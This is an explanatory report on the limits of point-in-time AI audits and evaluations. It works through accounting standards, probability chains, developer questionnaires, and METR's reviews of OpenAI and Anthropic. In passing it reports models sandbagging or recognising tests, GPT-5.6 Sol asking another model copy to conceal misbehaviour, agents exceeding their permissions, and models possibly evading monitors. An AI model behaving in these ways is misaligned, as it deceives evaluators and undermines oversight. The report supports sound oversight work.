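# What point-in-time audits and evaluations of AI systems can establish about future safety

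## What is a point-in-time assessment, and what does a claim about the future add to it?

A point-in-time assessment is an audit or evaluation that describes an AI system, or its developer, on a stated date or over a short stated period. An outside team might spend two weeks testing a new model before its release, or a month reading a company's security records and interviewing its staff, and publish what it found. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public usually read the result to learn whether the system or the company will be safe next month or next year. The findings are evidence about future safety only when combined with further assumptions, some of which concern events after the assessment.

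An audit is an independent check of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria. An evaluation is a test, under set conditions, of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. An audit may use evaluations as part of its evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the auditing of the most capable ("frontier") systems as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, auditors have deep and secure access to non-public information, and the audit covers the whole company, including its internal use of unreleased models.

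In *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, the policy researcher Miranda Bogen describes officials and companies using "audit", "evaluation" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to expose its flaws) sometimes as synonyms and sometimes for very different activities. Her team sorts assessments by how specific their question is and how independent the assessor is. New York City's Local Law 144 is highly specific, requiring independent audits of automated hiring tools against a particular bias metric. These audits yield comparable numbers but are poor at finding new forms of discrimination, so a clean result means that the measured number was acceptable. A developer's own staff, probing a model freely before release, may find unexpected problems but have little independence, and a clean result means that they did not find any.

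### Dates, versions and assessors

The as-of date is the date to which a finding applies, and it may fall well before publication. The testing window is the period in which the assessors had access to the system. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research reviewed the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents from 21 July to 11 August 2026. They assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, although OpenAI was expanding it during the review. They announced their findings on 22 October, three months after the as-of date. OpenAI said that it had since patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

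The version tested matters as well as the date. Assessors often receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one stage of training, and the developer may release a different one. For example, Apollo Research tested a near-final checkpoint "representative of" OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, according to *Scheming research*, its list of assessments.

NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* includes an estimate that a few dozen organisations worldwide do this kind of work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests, among other things, how long a task AI systems can carry out on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies AI systems and the quality of the tests that others run on them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body then called the AI Safety Institute,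 worked with its American counterpart to test OpenAI's o1 before the model's release in December 2024, during what NIST, the US standards agency, called "a limited period of pre-deployment access".

Index publishers assess AI systems less directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares developers' safety practices, relies partly on what the companies report. Its *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) includes a question about whether the developer commissioned outside tests before releasing a model. OpenAI answered yes and named the British and American institutes, METR, Apollo and a firm called Pattern Labs.

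### Reports on a date and reports on a period

Accountants distinguish between findings about a single date and findings about a period. When a company such as a payroll processor handles work for many client businesses, the clients' auditors need to know whether its controls, the procedures that prevent or catch errors, are sound. The international standard for reports on these controls, which appears in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), provides for two types. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's description of its system is fair and whether the controls were suitably designed on a specified date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout a specified period, and lists the tests and their results. That period is typically six to twelve months, according to the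 Cloud Security Alliance's *What is SOC 1?* (2025).

For a badge reader on a server-room door, a Type 1 report could establish that on 31 March the reader was in place and that its design, if it worked as described, would keep out people without badges. Only a Type 2 report could establish that the reader actually kept them out from April to the following March. The second finding is much stronger evidence about the company, because a well-designed control can still be badly run.

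Neither type of report covers anything after the date or period it examines. The model Type 2 report in the standard warns that controls may become inadequate or fail in future periods. Auditors have no duty to do further work on the controls after the date of their report, and they may not use the controls' success last year as a reason to test less this year. If the company adds plans for future improvements to the document that contains the auditor's opinion, the auditor may ask it to remove or restate them. The American standard for auditing a public company's financial controls, PCAOB's *AS 2201*, requires the auditor to give an opinion "as of" a specified date and to warn readers that projecting it into the future can go wrong, because conditions may change so that the controls no longer suffice or people may comply with them less well.

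Evaluating an AI model before release usually provides less direct evidence than a Type 2 report. An accountant testing whether a control operated looks for evidence that it worked in the actual business. Someone evaluating a model before release has no such history to examine and must usually build artificial tasks. The evaluator must then assume that the model will behave similarly in real use, an assumption that a Type 2 report largely avoids.

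### From "we found no serious problem" to "it will be safe"

A reader who starts from the sentence "we found no serious problem" and wants to arrive at "it will be safe" has to accept five further statements:

1. The information that the assessors received was true and complete.
2. Their tests found what was there to find.
3. The system behaves in use as it behaved in the tests.
4. The system and its surroundings stay the same.
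5. The organisation keeps up the practices that the assessors saw.

Suppose an invented company, Northfield, sells a coding agent, Plover, which writes and runs software with little supervision. In the first three weeks of March, an outside team reads Northfield's incident log and interviews its engineers. The team also gives Plover 400 tasks and watches for actions that exceed its permissions. It sees none and reports on 31 March that it found no serious problem. A bank reads the report and wants to run Plover on its own servers until the end of December.

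Northfield supplied the incident log, which could have been misleading even if nobody lied. If an engineer had filed two unauthorised deletions as ordinary bugs, the team would have designed its tests without knowing where the agent had gone wrong before. The tests could also have missed a rare fault. An agent that oversteps on average once in a thousand tasks has about a two-in-three chance of completing 400 tasks without overstepping. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour.

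The bank will also use Plover under different conditions from the test. The team ran it for an hour at a time on a sealed network with made-up data, while the bank will leave it running overnight with real passwords. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure that results apply much beyond the specific settings of a test. Even if Plover behaves the same way in both places, the March finding is about the version tested in March. In June Northfield ships an updated model under the old name, and the bank connects it to the payment system. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes to models, the software around them and how people use them can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks.

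Northfield's habits matter too. In March, two engineers read every flagged action on the day it occurs. By October, one of them has moved to another product, and flagged actions go unread for a week. The written procedure has not changed, so reviewing the company's documents again would not reveal the decline.

Now give each statement a probability of 0.9, on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. The probability that all five hold is the product:

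P(all five) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The running product falls from 0.9 to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66 and 0.59. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but they show that a reader can be fairly confident of every link when the chance that the whole chain holds is not much better than even. To reach 0.95 overall, each link would need about 0.99. If one link drops to 0.5 and the other four stay at 0.9, the product is 0.33, whichever link drops. Extra testing in March therefore does little for a bank whose main doubt is the June update.

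The five statements don't have to be independent for the multiplication to work, because each probability is conditional on the earlier statements. A company that hands over complete records may well be more likely to keep up its practices, and the last 0.9 should already allow for that. Multiplying five estimates made without regard to one another could give too low an answer when the statements tend to be true or false together. The figures also need an end date, because Plover is more likely to stay the same until May than until December.

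It would be a mistake to read 0.59 as the probability that Plover is safe. A broken link removes the support that the March report gave to the conclusion; it does not show that the agent is dangerous. The June update may even have made Plover more careful. If Plover is certain to be safe when all five statements hold, and has some probability q of being safe when at least one fails, then:

P(safe) = 0.59 + 0.41 × q

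If q is 0.8, the result is about 0.92, and if q is 0.2, it is about 0.67. Two people can agree about every link in the chain and still reach quite different conclusions about the agent, because q depends on matters outside the report, such as how similar agents have behaved elsewhere and the bank's own protections. The 0.59 is the part of the confidence that the assessment can supply, given the assumptions.

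Unfavorable findings need the same care. If assessors demonstrate a flaw in March, the system had that flaw in March, even if they missed others. Whether it still has the flaw in October depends on what the developer has done since.

### Description, condition and forecast

Reports on AI systems often fail to distinguish three kinds of claim. "In March, Plover completed 400 tasks without exceeding its permissions" describes the past, and the test records are enough to confirm or refute it. "While Northfield keeps the March version in service and a person approves every payment, Plover will not move money without authority" is a conditional claim. It needs evidence that the conditions are enough, and someone has to keep checking that they hold. "Plover will be safe until the end of December" is a forecast. It adds to the conditional claim a prediction that the conditions will last, which depends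 largely on Northfield's commercial decisions. Expertise in testing models gives an assessor no special insight into those decisions.

Conditional claims are routine in accounting. If a payroll processor's controls work only when its clients do their part, such as promptly reporting that an employee has left, the auditor must state that the control objectives also depend on the clients' controls. Brundage and colleagues similarly want findings about AI to come with explicit validity conditions, which are facts that must stay true for a finding to remain usable. A finding would lapse automatically when a key condition failed. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, likewise includes the conditions under which safety claims hold in its list of what outside reviewers should examine.

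Safety claims often don't say what period or conditions they cover. The Forum's example of a safety claim is "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". This could mean that the model gave no meaningful help when testers asked for it, that it won't give any while the current safeguards stay in place, or that it never will. There may be good evidence for the first reading and almost none for the last, but an ordinary reader is likely to take away the last.

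### Why the question became pressing in 2026

OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. But in 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their limits, the large developers began to offer outside assessment as part of their public response to safety concerns. In mid-September Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to employees', and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised a similar arrangement. On 29 September executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

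OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the assessor programme to the accord. Critics thought the programme fell well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

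Wider access would make the findings more trustworthy, but they would still cover only a limited period. According to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, Apollo has a team of six for four months, and METR's first assessment concerns a single large training run. OpenAI also set out the four claims that Apollo will assess. Two of them, that training did not incentivise subversion and that models have not attempted it during internal use, are about the past. A third, that strong evaluations "do not elicit subversion", is in the present tense but can rest only on evaluations already carried out. The fourth, that the reasoning behind subversion "would be detectable", is conditional, and its worth will depend on whether Apollo can say which monitors would detect it and in which models. None of the four is a forecast about the models OpenAI will train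 after Apollo's team has left.

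## What can a developer's own answers and documents establish?

The bank that read the March report on Plover relied on Northfield's incident log as well as the assessors' tests. Assessors of real AI companies also depend on developer-supplied information, meaning answers, documents, data or results that they get from the company rather than produce independently. On some questions, such as how the company trained a model, there may be no other source. How strongly this information supports a conclusion depends mainly on how likely the company would have been to supply the same answer if the truth were less favourable.

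### The AI Safety Index survey

The simplest way to collect developers' answers is to send every company the same questions. The Future of Life Institute did this for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It emailed 35 questions to nine developers on 20 April and stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing policies. Others covered outside testing before release, the company's own use of its models, and its safety practices and teams. The institute put the answers, highlighted as survey responses, into grading sheets with public documents, benchmark results and press reports. A panel of seven outside experts then graded the companies.

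Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, though xAI had answered the previous one.

The institute did not verify the answers. It acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. The grading sheets allowed some comparison, since graders could notice an answer that contradicted a news report or the company's published policy. But they had nothing to compare an answer with when it described a practice that nobody outside the company had seen. The institute made its questions about outside testing more specific in this edition. It asked companies to describe each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and commercial dependency on them, which is harder to answer vaguely than whether outside testing took place.

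One of the Index's 37 indicators records whether a company completed the survey. The institute set no fixed weights, so each expert decided how much that should matter. Not replying could also affect a company's other grades, because the experts then had only public evidence about it.

All five companies that answered scored higher overall than all four that did not. On a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+), those that answered averaged 1.83 and the others averaged 0.58. Companies with better practices may be more willing to answer, or answering may have given the experts more to reward. The lowest-scoring respondent, Z.ai, scored 0.88, and the highest-scoring non-respondent, Alibaba Cloud, scored 0.87. This suggests that answering did not by itself raise a company's score much, though it is only one pair of companies.

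The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to tell from poor practice. For example, the Index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. The company may have no such team, or it may have one that it has not described. A low grade for a silent company is good evidence that the company discloses little, but weaker evidence about what it does.

### METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5

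METR has used developers' answers more narrowly, to support its own tests. It spent three weeks evaluating gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, meaning that the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled humans that long. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), METR tentatively concluded that the model was unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, to mislead them strategically or sabotage their work, or to be capable of sustaining and copying itself outside human control ("rogue replication").

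But a model may score low because it lacks the ability or because it is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. In some runs gpt-5-thinking reasoned about being tested, and in one it correctly identified the exact test. METR had not used rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so it asked OpenAI for background information that would make sandbagging a less likely explanation. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls these questions a new "assurance checklist". The questions supported three assumptions.

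| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI asserted | What the answer was meant to rule out | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the evaluation. | OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | Low scores or innocent-looking reasoning that training had produced. | The scores could understate the model's ability, and reading its reasoning would be weak evidence. |
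| There was no reason to expect a large jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage research. | Its measured capabilities fitted the trend, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. | A model far better at deception than earlier ones. | METR could no longer treat undetected faking as beyond the model. |
| METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. | OpenAI knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results, and of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. | Stronger results inside the company, or better elicitation (the effort to get a system to show its full ability). | The time horizon could be too low, along with METR's estimate of the remaining safety margin. |

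METR reported more confidence that its measurements and monitoring results were not misleading, because OpenAI's answers complemented evidence METR had gathered itself. The model's time horizon was in line with those of earlier models, and an automated monitor had found no clear evidence of sandbagging in 789 runs. METR judged that faking all this undetected would have required an unlikely leap in the model's abilities, and OpenAI's answers made such a leap seem even less likely. According to OpenAI, the background information gave METR "much higher confidence" than in earlier pre-release evaluations.

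One false answer could undermine several pieces of evidence. If OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, both the scores and the 789 monitored runs would be less trustworthy, since both consist of the model's own output. A false answer about elicitation could hide a larger improvement than METR had allowed for. METR had said that its conclusions would probably survive further development, up to an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's earlier model o3 to GPT-5. On METR's measure, that improvement raised the time horizon from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes, a factor of 1.5. An undisclosed internal technique that doubled the horizon would have exceeded this allowance. GPT-5 might still have been safe, but METR's evaluation would no longer have supported that conclusion.

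METR asked for similar assurances when it evaluated a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This time it also assumed that the model had no unexpectedly easy opportunities to sabotage safety or security work inside the company. METR said it had not verified OpenAI's assertions and was assuming they were true.

One answer had changed in an important way. For GPT-5, OpenAI had said that it knew of no technique or tool that would drastically improve performance. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it said that it had shared any such technique or tool with METR, which leaves open that some existed. Another answer, in METR's summary, was about the reasoning of "GPT-5". This may have been a copying error, but the answer as written does not clearly cover GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

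### What a "yes" is worth

How much a favourable answer should change a reader's mind can be worked out with invented numbers. Suppose 70% of developers have a certain control, such as a rule that an engineer reads every flagged action within a day. Of those that have it, 95% say yes when asked, and the rest misunderstand the question or don't know. Let f be the false-yes rate, the share of developers without the control who also say yes. Bayes' rule then gives:

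P(control | yes) = (0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × f)

If f, the share of developers without the control who say yes, is 60%, the probability that a developer who says yes has the control is 0.665 / 0.845, or about 79%. If f is 5%, it is 0.665 / 0.680, or about 98%. Out of 1,000 developers, 665 say yes truthfully in both cases, but the number who say yes falsely drops from 180 to 15. A yes raises the probability from 70% by 9 percentage points in the first case and 28 in the second. If f were 95%, a yes would add nothing, because developers without the control would say yes as often as those with it. For a yes to make the reader 95% confident, f must be below about 12%.

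The result also depends on how common the control is. If only 20% of developers have it, a yes raises confidence that a developer has it to 28% when f is 60%, and to 83% when f is 5%. Questionnaires are therefore weakest on unusual practices, which are often what would distinguish a careful company from its competitors.

A "no" is usually more informative than a "yes", since companies have little reason to deny having a good practice. With f at 60%, a "no" lowers confidence that the company has the practice from 70% to about 23%.

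Precise wording may be the easiest way to reduce misleading yes answers. A company that once ran a single test on an older model could honestly answer yes to "Do you test your models for sabotage?" Asking for the date, the model version, the number of tasks and the name of whoever ran them leaves much less room for a generous interpretation and gives the assessor something to check. For instance, when OpenAI named its outside evaluators in the institute's 2025 survey, anyone could ask those evaluators what they had tested.

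A company could also be required to give an attestation, a formal statement that something is true, for which it can be held to account. A senior employee who must sign one has a reason to ask the engineers first, which should reduce careless errors, but also has a reason to narrow the statement. OpenAI's assertions to METR covered "direct" training pressure and "known" evidence. These qualifications make the assertions more likely to be true, but they also make them cover less.

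Penalties for wrong answers work only to the extent that a company expects to be caught. A £10 million fine costs a company £100,000 on average if the chance of discovery is 1%, and £2 million if it is 20%. In a voluntary survey, heavy penalties might also lead more companies to stay silent, as four of the nine in the AI Safety Index already did.

Spot checks raise the chance of discovering a false answer. Suppose an assessor examines a random quarter of the yes answers and recognises every false one among them. That removes 45 of the 180 false yeses, so confidence in the remaining answers rises only from 79% to 83%. But if most companies also answer truthfully because they expect a check, and f falls from 60% to 20%, there are only 60 false yeses before checking. The assessor catches 15 of them, and confidence reaches 94%. Most of the benefit comes from deterrence, so companies have to know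 about the checks before they answer.

None of these measures helps when a company does not know the truth itself. In June 2026 OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire from the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI also described incidents inside the company, including attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. A company has little reason to invent such incidents. METR (2026), which evaluated the model, took the disclosures as a good sign, reasoning that a company able to detect and report these incidents would probably notice more serious misalignment too.

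A later report of fewer incidents would be harder to interpret. METR pointed out that future models might have learned to evade OpenAI's monitoring, and that ordinary testing before release cannot determine whether they have, because that would take deep access to internal systems. OpenAI could truthfully say that it knew of no incidents whether there had been none or its monitoring had missed them. METR also warned that the public should not rely on its evaluation as robust formal oversight.

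### Reviewing a company's argument: Anthropic's February 2026 report

Some developers supply a whole argument about risk, which an outside reviewer can examine step by step. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The May 2026 review covers automated research and development (R&D). The concern is that an AI system that can do research by itself could greatly speed up the development of weapons or more capable AI.

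Anthropic claimed there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating R&D in any field. It argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and so could not automate AI research. It used AI research as an early proxy for other fields, which would make the risk in those fields very low as well.

Tests could no longer support the first step of this argument, because Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, scoring too well for them to show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in" replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it.

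METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes several problems with this survey. The lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. Staff could also see from the survey's title and opening that it would help decide whether the model had reached one of Anthropic's safety levels. The table containing the question had a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which METR thought might encourage reassuring answers.

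Five of the 16 initially chose something other than the lowest option. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk, so it would have missed anyone who misread the question and wrongly chose the lowest option.

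METR also doubted that staff can judge such things accurately. It reported that in its 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed the tools made them faster. This is a reason to distrust the estimates of Anthropic's staff, which could be too high or too low. It does not suggest that they were underrating Opus 4.6, since the developers in the trial overrated AI.

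Beyond the public report, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report, and some results from internal monitoring for signs that AI research was accelerating. METR also drew on material from an earlier review, including Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating R&D and that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but it was uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second. AI might carry out all the experiments and engineering while people still chose the research direction, and this could speed up progress enormously without full automation. Anthropic had also given no explicit argument that danger would appear in AI research earlier than in biology or cybersecurity.

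METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the company's report. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. If METR had relied on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed, and readers who know only that it agreed would miss this.

METR wrote two versions of the review. The original covered Anthropic's report as it stood on 27 April, and the update took account of corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR dropped two criticisms in the update. The first was that Anthropic had written that none of the five participants believed the model met the threshold, when one of them had never directly answered the question. METR had rated this miscount a significant issue. The second was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when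 describing the improvements the survey asked about, which slightly overstated the result.

These corrections changed METR's rating of how well Anthropic had presented its evidence, from a significant issue to no issues. They did not strengthen the evidence, and METR's overall verdict stayed the same. METR advised readers to use the original review and promised another version if Anthropic's final text differed in ways that mattered. METR (2026) had followed a similar procedure in March, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Handling corrections this way is efficient, but a favourable rating in an updated review partly depends on edits the company has yet to publish.

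### More access, and a different disagreement

METR wrote two reviews of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, and had very different access for each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". For the section on automated R&D, METR had a private version of the report and extensive internal data, which it studied as part of an 11-week investigation.

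In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR again agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models that existed on 15 July were low. But it now doubted one of Anthropic's factual claims, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR's main complaint had been that Anthropic's evidence did not support a conclusion that METR thought was correct.

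Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe its models had reached it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval includes 2, so the scores alone cannot show whether Anthropic had reached the threshold. The estimate also runs to October, while Anthropic's claim was about its models in July.

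METR again used staff opinion, but this time it could compare it with other data. Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR could not have told from these reports alone how much of the gain carried over into better models. The benchmark scores suggested that overall progress had roughly doubled.

Even with greater access, METR relied on information supplied by the developer. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had provided scores for unreleased models, estimates of how its models were progressing, and interviews with researchers. METR did not produce the scores, but it could do its own analysis, and a long series of test results is harder to shape towards a conclusion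 than a summary of 16 opinions. Outside readers can check much less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### False, selective, ambiguous and outdated statements

A developer's statement can mislead because it is false, selective, ambiguous or outdated. Reviewing documents helps most with ambiguity. METR could see from the survey form that "unlikely" covered everything from 0% to just under 50%, and that Anthropic's report had dropped the word "modest". A reviewer with only the published report could not have noticed the missing word.

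A false statement is easy to catch when it conflicts with records the reviewer can see. METR identified the miscounted survey response because Anthropic told it how that employee had replied. If the records themselves are wrong, as Northfield's incident log might have been, reviewers who rely on them will usually repeat the error. A company can also make false statements that it believes. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in August that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous uses. Any assurance during those months that the filters were fully working would have been false, even though the company believed it.

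Selective information is harder to detect, since every sentence in the document may be true. A reviewer can notice that an expected item is missing, such as the raw survey answers behind a summary, but cannot ask for a test result that nobody has mentioned. METR partly addressed this problem by asking OpenAI, in a checklist, whether it knew of any evidence that contradicted METR's results. If a company has such evidence and says no, it is easier to hold responsible for that false statement than for an omission.

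Reviewers can usually tell how old a document is and which models it covers. For example, METR noted that Anthropic's February report did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Some documents also make claims about later models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models within a stated scope. But a reviewer needs current information about a later model to know whether it falls within such a scope. The August report applied as of 15 July, so reviewers could not have learned from it about two more internal models that Anthropic finished training afterwards, one in August to September and one in September to October, as The Indian Express reported.

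### The case for asking the developer

Despite these weaknesses, evaluators still need developers' answers, because independent tests depend on facts that only the developer has. METR could measure how well gpt-5-thinking performed, but it could not tell from the scores whether OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning. If METR had not asked, it would have had to assume that OpenAI had not done so, without stating the assumption. Asking made the assumption explicit and put OpenAI's answer on record.

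A published or signed answer also creates accountability later. If a former employee or a court case revealed that one of OpenAI's assurances was false, readers could work out which of METR's conclusions depended on it, and OpenAI could not claim that nobody had asked. This accountability is weaker when the answer is vague, when no one can discover the truth, or when discovery has no consequences. People may also mistake a recorded answer for a verified one. METR stated plainly that it had not verified OpenAI's assertions about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which reduces this risk for people who read the statement.

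Information from developers is particularly important for claims about the future. METR used the trend in time horizons to estimate how capable OpenAI's models might become in the six months after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It could not rule out that a new algorithm or a very large increase in computing power would break the trend. METR hopes to use developers' plans to assess such possibilities in future. Outsiders have few other ways of learning, for example, that a company intends to train a model with ten times the computing power next spring.

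But a plan is weaker evidence than a fact about the past, because the company can change the plan without having lied. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Before the change, any of those companies could have truthfully said it had such a pledge, and a check of its documents at the time would have found nothing wrong.

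## What does a visit to the developer add?

Documents can describe a practice without showing whether anyone follows it. Northfield's written procedure, for example, didn't show that flagged actions were going unread for a week. Assessors who visit the company can discover this by questioning the engineers, watching them work and reading the records of that work. A visit helps to establish whether the company's information is complete and whether its staff follow its policies, but it can't show that they will keep following them after the assessors leave.

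### Interviews, samples and sensitive records

On site, assessors can interview staff separately. A manager answering for a team will often describe how the work is supposed to go. If assessors separately ask both of Northfield's engineers how long the last ten flagged actions waited, and one says a few hours while the other says a week, they know to investigate the delay. Matching answers are more convincing when the engineers had no chance to confer. Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that employees also help assessors find their blind spots.

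Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks people matter more to an auditor than files. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes him saying that an auditor given a million documents "can't get anything done", just like an auditor given none, so someone has to explain which documents matter.

Assessors on site may also be able to choose their own samples. Suppose 10% of the entries in Northfield's log of flagged actions show a late review. If Northfield picks 20 entries to send out, it can pick 20 punctual ones. If the assessors pick 20 at random, the probability that they see at least one late review is:

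1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

Although the two samples are the same size, assessors can infer much about the rest of the log only from the random one. Even a random sample depends on the log being complete. Assessors can test this by starting from another source, such as the agent's raw activity records, and checking whether the actions that should have raised a flag appear in the log.

Some evidence is too sensitive to send outside the company. According to Reuters, AI companies worry that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. An on-site inspection lets a company show source code or an unreleased model while keeping control of the copies. In OpenAI's three-week pilot in July and August 2026, outside researchers used devices that never left the premises. They found weaknesses in the company's monitoring system as of 21 July but did not verify the later fixes.

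Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes a broader case for testing from inside the developer. For many risks, it argues, a company's rules, safeguards and working habits matter as much as the properties of the model. Apollo's examples include whether a company's monitors cover all the places where it runs its models, and how the company responds when a model does something worrying. A tester who has only the finished model can't find out either of these things.

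### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

The four organisations that OpenAI named on 16 November are "embedded" assessors, which work inside the company for a period instead of testing a model from outside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out a separate task for each. The table combines the terms in that document with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Alignment here means that a model does what its developers intend, and reinforcement learning is training in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs.

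| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. | Selected models and checkpoints, code, training data, reasoning and reward records, monitoring systems | The access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. |
| METR | Its staff look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. | Samples of checkpoints, training and test transcripts, and monitoring records | The assessment covers one reinforcement learning run, OpenAI's largest. |
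| Transluce | Its staff spend six weeks on site reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. | Selected models, the evaluations and their results, safety documents, some researchers | Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Goodfire | Its researchers study the inside of models to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. | Internal models and systems | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. |

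METR's assessment covers a single training run, within which METR chooses what to look for and how. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two had preliminarily agreed on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors but had not settled its scope.

Transluce and OpenAI also plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how evaluation results affect decisions to release a model. That would fill an important gap, because a company can run excellent tests and then release the model regardless of the results.

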